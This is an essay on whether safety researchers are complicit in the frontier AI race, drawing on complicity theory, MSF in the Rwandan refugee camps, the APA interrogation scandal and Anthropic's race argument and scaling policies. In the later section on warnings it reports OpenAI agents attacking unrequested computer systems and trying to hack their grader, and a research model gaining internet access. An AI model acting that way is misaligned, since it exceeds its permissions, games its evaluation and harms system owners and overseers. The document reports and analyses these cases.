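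Pauer-Studer worries instead that intentions are too easy to disown. Her example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the SS courts who investigated concentration-camp officers. In 1943 he arrested the head of the Gestapo at Auschwitz for 2,000 killings carried out without orders. He also obtained a warrant against Adolf Eichmann for misappropriating diamonds. But he could do nothing about the extermination that Hitler and Himmler had ordered, and his biggest trial suited Himmler, who wanted to deter camp commandants from corruption. Morgen never intended the genocide and was shocked to discover it. Pauer-Studer still finds him complicit, because he saw himself as pursuing justice while he served an institution that made justice impossible.

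No AI company is remotely like the SS, but a safety researcher can ask herself the same question. If safety concerns could never override the release schedule, "safety researcher" would be a false description of her job, however good her work was. OpenAI released Astra after testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe, which is evidence that safety concerns can't override the schedule there, but it also paused a large training run to tighten security, which is evidence that they can.

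### Contributing by degrees

*On complicity and compromise* (2017), Lepora and Goodin's short summary of their book, defines complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that somebody else commits. The contribution has to be at least potentially causal. People who carry out the wrong together are co-principals, and each bears full responsibility. People whose conduct could not have affected the wrong are not complicit in it, although they may deserve blame for something else.

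In the book itself, Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, make a helper's blame depend on how bad the wrong is, how responsible she is for her own act, how much she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. The online summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the relation as an equation:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the blame for complicity, and BF is the badness of the main wrong. RF, the responsibility factor, depends on whether the contributor acted voluntarily and whether she knew, or could and should have known, that she was contributing and that what she contributed to was wrong. CF, the contribution factor, covers how essential her help was, how close it came to the harm, whether she could undo it and whether she helped plan the wrong. SP is how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

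A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery, but his RF is zero, so his blame is zero. Somebody who hates the robbery but knowingly and freely helps with it has an SP of zero and still gets some blame from the first half of the equation. Oddly, the second half leaves out badness, so sharing a shoplifter's purpose would add as much blame as sharing a murderer's, unless SP already allows for the difference. Nobody can measure these quantities, so the equation is best used to check that one has considered each factor.

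A helper's blame depends on the wrong itself, not on how blameworthy the main wrongdoer is. In one of the book's cases, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and Jim does. Jim has done the worse thing, but Sam deserves more blame because Jim acted under duress. A researcher therefore can't reduce her own share of the blame by pointing out that the AI race leaves her chief executive no real choice, unless it leaves her no real choice either.

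All this blame is *pro tanto*, meaning it counts against her before anyone considers what can be said in her favour. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, apply the scheme to fertility doctors. A clinic advertises extra treatments with little evidence behind them, and its board urges doctors to offer them routinely. A doctor who does so is complicit, because the clinic can't sell the treatments without doctors. A colleague who never offers them but knows and says nothing is only acquiescing. Both are obliged to respond, perhaps by challenging the policy, reducing their own part in it, or openly explaining why they go along with it while raising concerns. Whether the complicit doctor deserves blame overall depends on how she responds.

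### Four posts at one company

Applying either account requires specifying the wrong. Suppose it is exposing everyone to a risk of catastrophe to stay ahead of rivals. (If the race argument is sound and the company is right to build, there may be no wrong to be complicit in.) Four people join the company knowing this, and all had other offers, so RF is 1 for each. Suppose BF is also 1. The other figures below are invented, but they show how the equation gives different results for different posts.

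| Post | Contribution (CF) | Shared purpose (SP) | Blame (CB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training larger models | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Building product safeguards | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Alignment science | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Dangerous-capability testing | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The engineer who trains larger models creates the dangerous thing. Lepora and Goodin might well class him as a co-principal, like the consultants in the online summary who customise and install a database that an oppressive regime uses to track innocent people. In that case the equation understates his responsibility, because it is meant for helpers.

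Product safeguards include filters that stop a model from explaining how to make a weapon. If the main danger is misuse, a researcher who builds these safeguards reduces the risk that makes the project wrong. If the main danger is loss of control over the systems themselves, she mostly makes the product easier to sell. Assessing her contribution therefore requires a forecast of where the harm will come from.

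The alignment scientist contributes through capability spillover, when her safety research also makes the organisation's models more capable. How much she contributes this way is an empirical question, but she can limit it somewhat by choosing problems whose solutions would do little to make models more useful.

The tester adds almost nothing to the model's abilities, and she may find a reason to stop its release. Her figure is low on the assumption that a bad result could delay a release. If executives release every model regardless and show her tests to regulators as proof of care, her contribution might rise to 0.4, and she would be more complicit than the alignment scientist.

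Kutz would probably hold all four accountable, because all four knowingly work for the company's success. They would owe different things afterwards, but none could excuse herself by saying that she only did the safety part. His treatment of Miriam does suggest distinguishing them by whether their work would still make sense if the company stopped building larger models. The training engineer's would not, while the alignment scientist could do some of hers at a university, on models that anyone can download. The tester is the hardest to place, because her work presupposes that somebody is building dangerous models, but only as a fire inspector's work presupposes buildings that might burn.

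The two accounts have different implications for people who make no difference. If an equally good engineer would have taken the training job, Kutz's verdict stays the same. For Lepora and Goodin, the contribution may shrink, but it need not vanish. They count help that would have been essential if events had gone slightly differently, as with a back-up assassin who never has to fire. An engineer who could easily have been indispensable is in a similar position.

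They also disagree about people outside the company. Suppose a professor publishes a better method of training large models, knowing who will use it. She hasn't joined anything, so Kutz's principle doesn't obviously apply to her. For Lepora and Goodin, she is complicit if she knew, or should have known, what she was contributing to. A researcher who moves from a company to a university could therefore stop being complicit on Kutz's account but remain about as complicit as before on Lepora and Goodin's. An independent evaluator with early access to a company's models falls somewhere in between, like the reporter travelling with a military unit in Iraq whom the blog post on Kutz describes as a hard case.

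Lepora and Goodin's account is more useful to someone choosing between posts, because it gives her a reason to prefer one in testing to one in training. Kutz's account does more to guard her against self-deception once she has the job.

### Making the project look acceptable

A safety researcher can also help a company simply by being there. Her presence may reassure hesitant recruits, colleagues with doubts, and politicians deciding whether to regulate. This is legitimation, and it can happen even if nobody plans it. When a company does it deliberately, it is called safety-washing. Hugo Slim (2013), reviewing *On Complicity and Compromise*, notes that critics regularly accuse aid organisations of legitimising vicious regimes.

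Lepora and Goodin can treat this as an ordinary contribution. They call keeping close company with wrongdoers "consorting", which isn't complicity by itself but becomes complicity when it encourages the wrong. Donohue (2021), in *A Deliberative Conception of Moral Complicity*, goes further and argues that complicity doesn't require any effect. In her opening example, Agatha tells her roommate Brianna that she plans to cheat in an exam. Brianna hopes she won't but only nods along, and Agatha would have cheated whatever Brianna said. Donohue thinks Brianna is complicit because we have duties towards other people's decisions, including duties to speak sincerely and to take care that our conduct doesn't confirm their false beliefs. People can fail in these duties by acting as though a wrong were permissible. A respected researcher who thinks a project is reckless but works on it without saying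 so may be failing in the same way.

Some critics within the field say that the companies justify very risky work chiefly by pointing to alignment research, so the complicity of alignment researchers helps keep the race going. They argue that if all these researchers resigned together and explained why, politicians might finally see how dangerous the situation is.

Researchers who work inside the companies doubt this. Much of what politicians take for alignment work is ordinary product work, such as stopping a model from flattering its users or cheating on its tasks. Most people who do that work aren't worried about catastrophe and would stay, so the company could point to them instead. This is a fair answer to the prediction about mass resignation, but a weaker defence of any one researcher. It shows that she adds little to the company's legitimacy, which lowers her share on Lepora and Goodin's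 account, but Donohue's account doesn't require her to have any effect.

A better defence is for the researcher to disagree in public. In a talk or an interview, she can say in a sentence or two that she thinks the race is reckless and would rather everyone stopped. After that, nobody can fairly cite her presence as approval. Critics add that if the company stopped letting her discuss her research because of such a remark, she would have good reason to suspect that it wanted her for show, since Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies have said similar things.

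Defenders of the companies reply that press officers are paid to protect the company's image and don't speak for the engineers or executives who decide how to build and release models, so a warning from the press office proves little. But she could take the matter to senior managers, and she would learn more from their answer. At least one company, Anthropic, tolerates some dissent, since Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks have both spoken publicly about the danger while working there, though tolerating dissent can also legitimise a company by making it look open-minded.

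Public disagreement also doesn't change the practical help she gives. Donohue considers Betsy, who drives Adam to a bank so that he can rob it. Driving him would still seem to make her complicit even if she had told him that robbery is wrong. Similarly, a training engineer who denounces the race every week is still training the model. Speaking out most reduces a researcher's share in what the organisation does when her main contribution is her good name.

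### The camps in Zaire and Tanzania

The aid agencies with "spattered hands" that Rubenstein studied faced an extreme form of this problem. Between April and July 1994, militias and soldiers killed 800,000 to a million Rwandan Tutsi. Many of those responsible then fled abroad and took hundreds of thousands of Rwandans with them, some by force (Binet 2026, *Rwandan Refugee Camps in Zaire and Tanzania 1994-1995*).

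Cholera broke out in the camps in July. A chronology from MSF (2025) records that its Dutch section announced 10,000 cases and 800 deaths around Goma, in Zaire, by 22 July. Once the epidemic was over, MSF's staff could see that the killers were running the camps. They diverted aid on a large scale, threatened refugees who wanted to go home, and planned to reconquer Rwanda. In November the aid agencies in Zaire asked the UN Security Council for an international police force to separate the killers from the refugees, but they did not get one.

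MSF's national sections agreed about what was happening but drew different conclusions. The French section left Zaire in November 1994 and Tanzania in December, and publicly explained why. It held that a humanitarian organisation has no mandate except the one it gives itself, and refused to strengthen or legitimise the perpetrators. It also had a more practical reason for leaving Tanzania. The Moscow Times' *Charity Quits Camps* quotes the section's coordinator there, Fiona Terry, as saying that 2 to 4% of the refugees were malnourished, compared with about 7% of Tanzanians.

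The Belgian, Dutch and Spanish sections stayed because the refugees still needed help and the sections thought there was more they could try. The Belgians began what they called "humanitarian resistance" to reduce the killers' control over the aid. The Dutch documented conditions to press foreign governments to act. Nothing had improved by July 1995, so both sections decided to leave, and they were gone by the end of the year.

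By Lepora and Goodin's measure, every section was complicit for a time. The wrong was extreme, the staff knew that their supplies were feeding it, and only the lack of any shared purpose reduced their blame. But while cholera was killing hundreds of people, helping was clearly worth it. The case for staying weakened as the medical need fell and the attempts at reform failed. An AI researcher could review her position in the same way, by asking whether the danger she came to reduce is still there, whether her work is reducing it, and whether her attempts to change the company are making progress. Slim reports that Lepora and Goodin hope people will notice their complicity before they cross a major threshold and find it hard to turn back.

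The comparison favours the aid workers in some respects. Their patients were in front of them, whereas the people a safety researcher hopes to save may never have been in danger, or may be beyond her help. MSF also had its own money and name, so it could leave and speak as an organisation, but a researcher works for the people she distrusts. However, the camps' leaders had already committed genocide and openly meant to finish it, while an AI company is risking a harm it hopes will never happen.

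Even in hindsight, it isn't clear which sections were right. *The Protection of Civilians and ethics of humanitarian governance* describes how some people see complicity in efforts that others admire as a willingness to get one's hands dirty. Such disputes, like those about joining AI companies, often come from different beliefs about the alternatives and about what would happen if nobody acted.

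### Psychologists as safety monitors

After the attacks of September 2001, the US military and the CIA interrogated prisoners using methods that included stress positions and sleep deprivation. Psychologists advised the interrogators at Guantánamo Bay. In June 2005 a task force of the American Psychological Association produced 12 ethical guidelines for this work, and the association's board adopted them within a week. The guidelines forbade torture but didn't say which methods counted as torture, and the government defined the word very narrowly at the time.

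The association later hired outside lawyers, Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, to investigate. They reviewed more than 50,000 documents and interviewed 148 people. In *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (2015), they concluded that officials of the association had colluded with the Defense Department to keep the guidelines loose, mainly to please the department, which employed many psychologists and paid for much of their research. The lawyers found no evidence that these officials knew about the harsh interrogation programme, but the officials had strong reasons to suspect abuse and deliberately avoided finding out. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, they could and should have known, so their ignorance doesn't excuse them.

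Defenders of the psychologists' role said it protected prisoners. People with power over others tend to use more and more of it unless somebody stops them, and a psychologist could watch for this and step in. Military schools that train soldiers to withstand capture already used such monitors. Hoffman and colleagues accepted that a monitor could be valuable and that psychologists might be good at the job, but objected that the same psychologist was also supposed to make the interrogation effective. She would be under pressure to help extract information that might prevent an attack, would probably have to work with the same interrogator again, and would have no clear rule to cite when she thought he had gone too far. Hoffman and colleagues called the idea "either naïve or intentionally disingenuous" and noted that the association could have limited psychologists to monitoring but chose not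 to.

Three members of the task force from outside the Defense Department approved the guidelines despite their doubts. One of them, Michael Wessells, had argued for naming forbidden methods. The association's ethics director promised him a casebook with specific examples in four to six months, and Wessells resigned when it hadn't appeared after about half a year. The association's leaders went on citing the three approvals as proof that the guidelines weren't simply the department's own. The approvals gave the guidelines legitimacy because the three members were known to have doubts.

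The association at first accepted the findings, releasing the report on 10 July 2015 and announcing policy changes in response (Social Science Space, 2015). But three retired military psychologists sued for defamation (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2023, *Banks v. Hoffman*). On 15 May 2026, an appeals court in Washington reversed the dismissal of the suit and sent it back for the parties to gather evidence, according to TechFreedom (2026), which filed a brief in the case. That June, Brown, Zycherman and Veile (2026) supported the defendants' request for a rehearing with their *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. They say the judges focused on whether a March 2005 military guidance document contradicts the lawyers' conclusions. The dispute over collusion is therefore still open, but the objection to combining the two roles doesn't depend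 on it.

That objection applies fairly directly to AI companies. A tester whose bonus depends on the launch, or an alignment scientist who must also make the model more useful, has a similar conflict. Putting testers under a different manager would help, as would written limits that don't depend on anyone's courage. Testing a model is still much cleaner morally than assisting at an interrogation. Nobody suffers during the test, and other people can often repeat it, whereas few outsiders could see what happened at Guantánamo. A tester can also refuse to help with training, which would make her only a monitor.

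In 2006, as Democracy Now! reported, the American Psychiatric Association and the American Medical Association barred their members from taking part in military interrogations. A psychiatrist ordered to assist could point to a profession-wide rule. The psychologists' code gave them less support. Since 2002 it had allowed them to obey a law or a superior's order that conflicted with their ethics, if they couldn't resolve the conflict.

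The nearest equivalent for AI researchers is the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals. The 2018 version requires members to avoid causing harm, report signs of risks that might lead to it, and take extraordinary care over the risks of machine-learning systems. If their leaders fail to act, members may have to blow the whistle. A worried researcher can cite this code to her manager, but it doesn't prohibit any particular kind of model or release. People can also train models without belonging to the ACM, so a researcher who refuses an assignment on ethical grounds can't count on the next person being bound by the same code.

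## Judging whether a careful competitor is better than none

Nobody can be complicit in a project that isn't wrong. Anthropic's leaders think theirs isn't, because they believe the world is safer with a careful company near the front of the AI race than it would be without one. Spelled out, the race argument goes like this:

1. Other companies and governments will build extremely powerful AI whether or not this company does.
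2. Some of them will be less careful.
3. A careful company near the front can make the outcome safer.
4. The good it does there is greater than the harm it does by speeding up the race.
5. So the careful company should keep building.

Anthropic has made most of these claims in public. Olson's *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* quotes a June 2026 blog post in which the company granted that slowing recursive self-improvement would be good. It added that if a slowdown let the least cautious developers catch up, "it could leave everyone less safe". In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave its development to authoritarian powers. Physicists who feared a German atomic bomb had reasoned similarly.

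Olson calls this logic circular and unfalsifiable. It is self-reinforcing rather than strictly circular, because each company founded on it becomes another competitor that the next founders can cite. In *The Singularity Paradox*, the blogger Alberto Romero gives a compressed history in which people started xAI to stop Anthropic from winning, Anthropic to stop OpenAI, and OpenAI to stop DeepMind. Each set of founders could truthfully say that others would build AI anyway. The argument isn't quite unfalsifiable either, since we can look at what a company does when being careful puts it at a disadvantage, and at whether its rivals follow.

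### What the company would have to achieve

A careful company might reduce the danger by building the most powerful systems first, or by changing how others build them. Amodei emphasises the second. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he says his "Race to the Top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

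He also admits a difficulty. The leading company can pull the others up with more force, but being ahead also accelerates the field.

A little algebra shows what has to be true for the trade to be worth making. Let r be the chance of catastrophe if the company did not exist. Its presence speeds up the race and so raises everyone's risk by a. Its research, example and lobbying lower everyone's risk by s. With probability q it gets to the most powerful systems first, and in that case its extra care lowers the risk by a further g. The chance of catastrophe with the company in the race is then

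r + a − s − qg

and this is less than r only if s + qg is greater than a.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the company has a 30% chance of being first and that its extra care would then reduce the risk by 10 percentage points, for an expected reduction of 3 points. If its influence on others reduces the risk by another 2 points, the company makes the world safer as long as its racing adds less than 5. If it has no influence on others and its racing adds 4 points, the world would be safer without it, even though it is the most careful competitor. People who defend Anthropic by comparing it with OpenAI have therefore shown only that its extra care would reduce the risk if it were first.

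Before joining Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith tried to compare the AI landscape with and without the company. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), he wrote that he felt worse about the version without it. He thinks frontier companies are well placed to do some valuable things that Anthropic is unusually likely to do: study frightening behaviour in its own models and publish the results, set good norms for the industry, push for the right regulations and pauses, use its AI systems for alignment research when the time comes, and raise the alarm. He judges that these outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the AI race, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be.

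Carlsmith adds a serious caveat in a footnote. Anyone who imagines the world without Anthropic should also imagine what its staff would be doing instead. Some would presumably have tested models for governments, taught, or campaigned. If that work would have lowered the risk by w, the company has to meet a higher standard, and s + qg must exceed a + w. But w could also be small or even negative, because some of these people would have stayed at OpenAI and made its models more powerful. Carlsmith's thought experiment doesn't settle the question, because the answer depends on what a few thousand people would have done otherwise, which nobody can observe.

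He is also wary of any case for Anthropic that relies on its doing the right thing at a crippling commercial cost. This matters because the actions on his list would cost the company quite different amounts. Publishing alignment research is fairly cheap and attracts recruits, whereas calling for a halt to its own industry could cost it nearly all its business.

### The four kinds of help

Anthropic's original reason for building large models was research. It argued that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Amodei now says that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he says, offer almost endless insight. This is a persuasive case for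 access, but anyone using it to justify another frontier company still has to show that access requires one. Amodei himself proposes giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's. If every leading company did that, outsiders could do more of the research without founding or joining a competitor.

Rivals have copied some of Anthropic's practices. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces parts of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act to such frameworks. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down,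 Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

The copying may be shallower than it looks. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz finds that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, mainly because both have intellectual property to protect. His larger objection is that Anthropic draws others into a race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as well as a race to improve practices, and he thinks even its best practices are woefully inadequate. If he is right, s is real but small.

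Warnings are worth more when the people giving them have something to lose by it. Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan, and a company rarely gains by printing that. Amodei was more specific in his September essay, which described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. He added that similar but milder incidents had happened at Anthropic.

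The same warnings can also make building look acceptable. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincere but thinks that if they are building AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Rob Miles, debating him, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on safety, though he too would prefer that nobody were progressing towards superintelligence. Shapira's claim is hard to test because politicians and investors had many other reasons to think that building AI was acceptable.

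The record on regulation is the most contested. Amodei fought a 2025 attempt to stop American states from regulating AI, and Anthropic supported SB 53. But according to Mint, the Center for AI Safety alleges that the company tried to weaken proposed laws in California and New York while publicly supporting oversight. In autumn 2026 somebody leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Mowshowitz thought it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. By the end of November Amodei was arguing for a good position, different from the one critics found in the draft. He said that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause carelessly.

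### Rivals who would race anyway

Suppose two companies each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other does, a company scores more by racing, so both race and end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and critics of the AI companies say the race argument is simply the reasoning that leads both players to this worse result.

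Some theories of rational choice offer a way out. If the players think alike, each can expect the other to choose as it does, so each should act on the policy it wants everyone to follow. Applied to AI, this reasoning would imply that Anthropic should hold back.

Carlsmith replies that the theory works only among players who think alike. Some current and potential developers have stated beliefs and intentions that suggest they would press ahead whatever anyone else did. They would not match Anthropic's restraint, so even under the theory Anthropic has no reason to act as though they would.

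This seems right, but it shows only that holding back alone wouldn't end the race. Holding back might still slow the race, since a company that drops out stops spending on larger models and stops pressing its rivals to match them. How much this matters again depends on the size of a. The reply also covers only rivals who really are unconditional racers, and a company can easily put too many rivals in that group.

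Reactions to Amodei's call to slow down in September 2026 gave some evidence about who might back a slowdown. Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* records that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called it a scheme to preserve American monopoly and shut China out. These reactions don't prove that either government would refuse a deal on better terms. Amodei's plan keeps American controls on chip exports to China, so Chinese officials had reason to dislike it even if they wanted a slower race.

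Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then wants the United States to bargain hard for an international slowdown. Development would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could manage without losing. Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable. They disagree partly because he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while the forecasters think it would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China.

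Carlsmith's position is closer to the critics' than his job at Anthropic suggests. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic will play an important part in it. He believes that no company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that the medical and economic benefits do not justify building superintelligence with current knowledge. To him, the only viable justification left is that somebody else would build it anyway. He accepts that it may at some point be right for Anthropic to drop out of the race unilaterally, and wishes he were more confident that it would. For anyone who shares these views, the case for the company depends entirely on the claims about rivals.

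### How the race got faster

Critics who wrote histories of Anthropic in 2025 begin with its founders' earlier work at OpenAI. Dario Amodei helped to lead the team there that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. In January 2020 he and three other future founders of Anthropic co-wrote a paper on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Anyone who read it could see that spending more on these would produce better models.

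According to the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, while some colleagues wanted to scale up gradually. Researchers at the time considered a few dozen chips a lot. Amodei reasoned that OpenAI should build the largest model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, so that careful people would have a lead they could use to work on safety.

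Hao's history also casts doubt on the claim that others would have scaled up language models if OpenAI hadn't. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind these models, yet its executives didn't put language models first until ChatGPT alarmed them at the end of 2022. A Chinese researcher told Hao that nobody in China would have received a billion dollars for such a vague project. Somebody would probably have scaled up the models eventually, but if OpenAI brought this forward by even two or three years, safety researchers lost time they would now very much like to have.

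The future founders of Anthropic helped OpenAI get ahead for the sake of safety, but OpenAI kept the lead when they left. This is perhaps the most awkward part of the story for defenders of the race argument. A careful group inside a company can build up an advantage without controlling who uses it later, and much the same could happen to Anthropic if its leadership changed.

Anthropic began more cautiously. It trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose not to release it at the time. Carlsmith counts this sort of restraint as costly and sincere. By March 2024, however, Anthropic was presenting Claude 3 Opus as an advance on existing models. Carlsmith finds some evidence that early investors believed the company had committed to not pushing the frontier. If it did make that commitment and broke it, he says, there is reason to trust its other promises less. He distinguishes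 breaking a commitment from gaining people's trust through genuine reluctance that later gives way.

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes the same drift from inside Anthropic. Shaya Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and resigned about three months before he published the letter in November 2026. As he tells it, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He believes the company has sped up the race by advancing the frontier itself, by pressing OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improvement, and by giving Chinese developers a strong model whose outputs they can use to train their own (distillation).

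Nobody has a good measure of how much Anthropic has affected the speed of its competitors. Other companies were also investing heavily, and some of what Zarkesh attributes to Anthropic would have happened under pressure from OpenAI alone. Still, one of the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's charges against Anthropic is that it has deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, and it is difficult to believe that a company with deals that large has had only a slight effect.

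### When staying ahead becomes the good cause

Zarkesh thinks that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that Amodei cares deeply about the world. But he argues that when a company in a race believes it is more likely than its competitors to do good, staying ahead seems altruistic, and a compromise on safety that protects its lead can look like the safer choice. Over time, he grew disturbed by how strong the case had to be before Anthropic would risk falling behind.

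Zarkesh also observes that the company's staff have an incentive to go on thinking badly of OpenAI. The value of being first depends on g, the gap between the company's own care and everybody else's, and the company judges both. If its staff came to think better of OpenAI, their estimate of g would shrink, and so would their reason for racing. Zarkesh felt this himself. As he became less cynical about other people, he became less comfortable with his own work, and he didn't see how much he had been reasoning from what he wanted to believe until he had left. He blames hawkish attitudes within the company towards its competitors and China for making cooperation harder.

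The Week's *Anthropic* reports a similar observation from another former employee, who told the *Washington Post* that many colleagues think it "responsible" for the firm to gain more power, because they believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit.

Zarkesh changed his mind partly through hundreds of conversations with people at rival companies, in AI safety and in the press, who have their own incentives. Some low opinions of rivals are also correct, and OpenAI's release of Astra gave competitors a reason to distrust it that wasn't wishful thinking. But his point holds even if OpenAI is untrustworthy, as long as Anthropic would have something to lose by discovering that OpenAI was trustworthy.

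The signatories of the November 2026 statement against Anthropic, who include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, make the accusation more bluntly. They say that the company has undercut its own safety pledges and "lobbied for self-serving regulation", and they call on people to reject what they see as a reckless attempt to gain power in the name of the greater good. The physicist Max Tegmark, who also signed, told The National that Anthropic's leaders boast to prospective investors that self-improvement is their competitive advantage.

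Anthropic's filing with the American securities regulator supports part of this. According to Mint, the company described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude can help build the next, and said this might give it an advantage. Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

Anthropic's spokesperson answered critics by saying that the company remains true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. Amodei has given a fuller answer, treating self-improvement as a spectrum from AI that helps write code to AI that builds its own successors without human involvement or understanding. He says it would be dangerous for any company to go to the far end, and wants a law to prevent it. His position is consistent, but it leaves Anthropic free to move part of the way along the spectrum, and the filing shows that the company expects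 to profit from doing so.

Amodei had also replied to Calvin's charges in October, with a list of costly decisions Anthropic had made. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, picks out the decisions to hold back the company's model Mythos for four months and to turn away customers under Chinese control. Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions on the list were costly, but he thinks Anthropic had little choice in several cases.

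### The promise to pause

Until 24 February 2026, a defender of Anthropic could point to its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that promise. It makes safety recommendations for the whole industry, includes a roadmap of Anthropic's own goals, and provides for regular risk reports, some with outside review.

Anthropic's new policy contains the race argument almost word for word. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's statement that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

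Holden Karnofsky had argued for the change inside Anthropic and defended it on the day it came out, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected people to be upset at losing what he called the "binding ourselves to the mast" approach, after Ulysses, who had himself tied up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had said from early on that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He thought the implied promise to stop had distorted the company's planning, because a team that must meet an impossible standard or halt the business will be tempted to define the standard so that it has already met it. Ambitious but achievable goals, with public reports on progress, might in his view get more real safety work done.

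This is a reasonable account of how rules can go wrong inside an organisation, but it is less reassuring about races. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz notes that the company now commits to delay only if it is in the lead, and that the policy sets no conditions it must meet before releasing a model. If Anthropic will be careful only as far as its competitors allow, it can offer less extra care when they are less careful, and the premise that rivals are reckless starts to weaken the case for the company. The policy has also kept changing, reaching *Version 3.4* (2026) by 8 July.

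Anthropic behaved better in those months than it had promised to. It held Mythos back from February to June, and Amodei has said that the delay probably used up much of its lead of several months. This is the best evidence for the race argument, because a company that was ahead gave up part of its lead for safety. It also counts against the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its commitment. Anthropic was still at the frontier after waiting four months, so delays of that length evidently don't put reckless competitors ahead.

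### The pauses of autumn 2026

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. When it resumed, it ran its frontier training without a live internet connection.

On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*; key passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks very substantial when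 American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable.

The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate the effects of both measures. The training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. Each week of training delay postpones them by a third to half a day, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The less publicised waiting period has a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the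 first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

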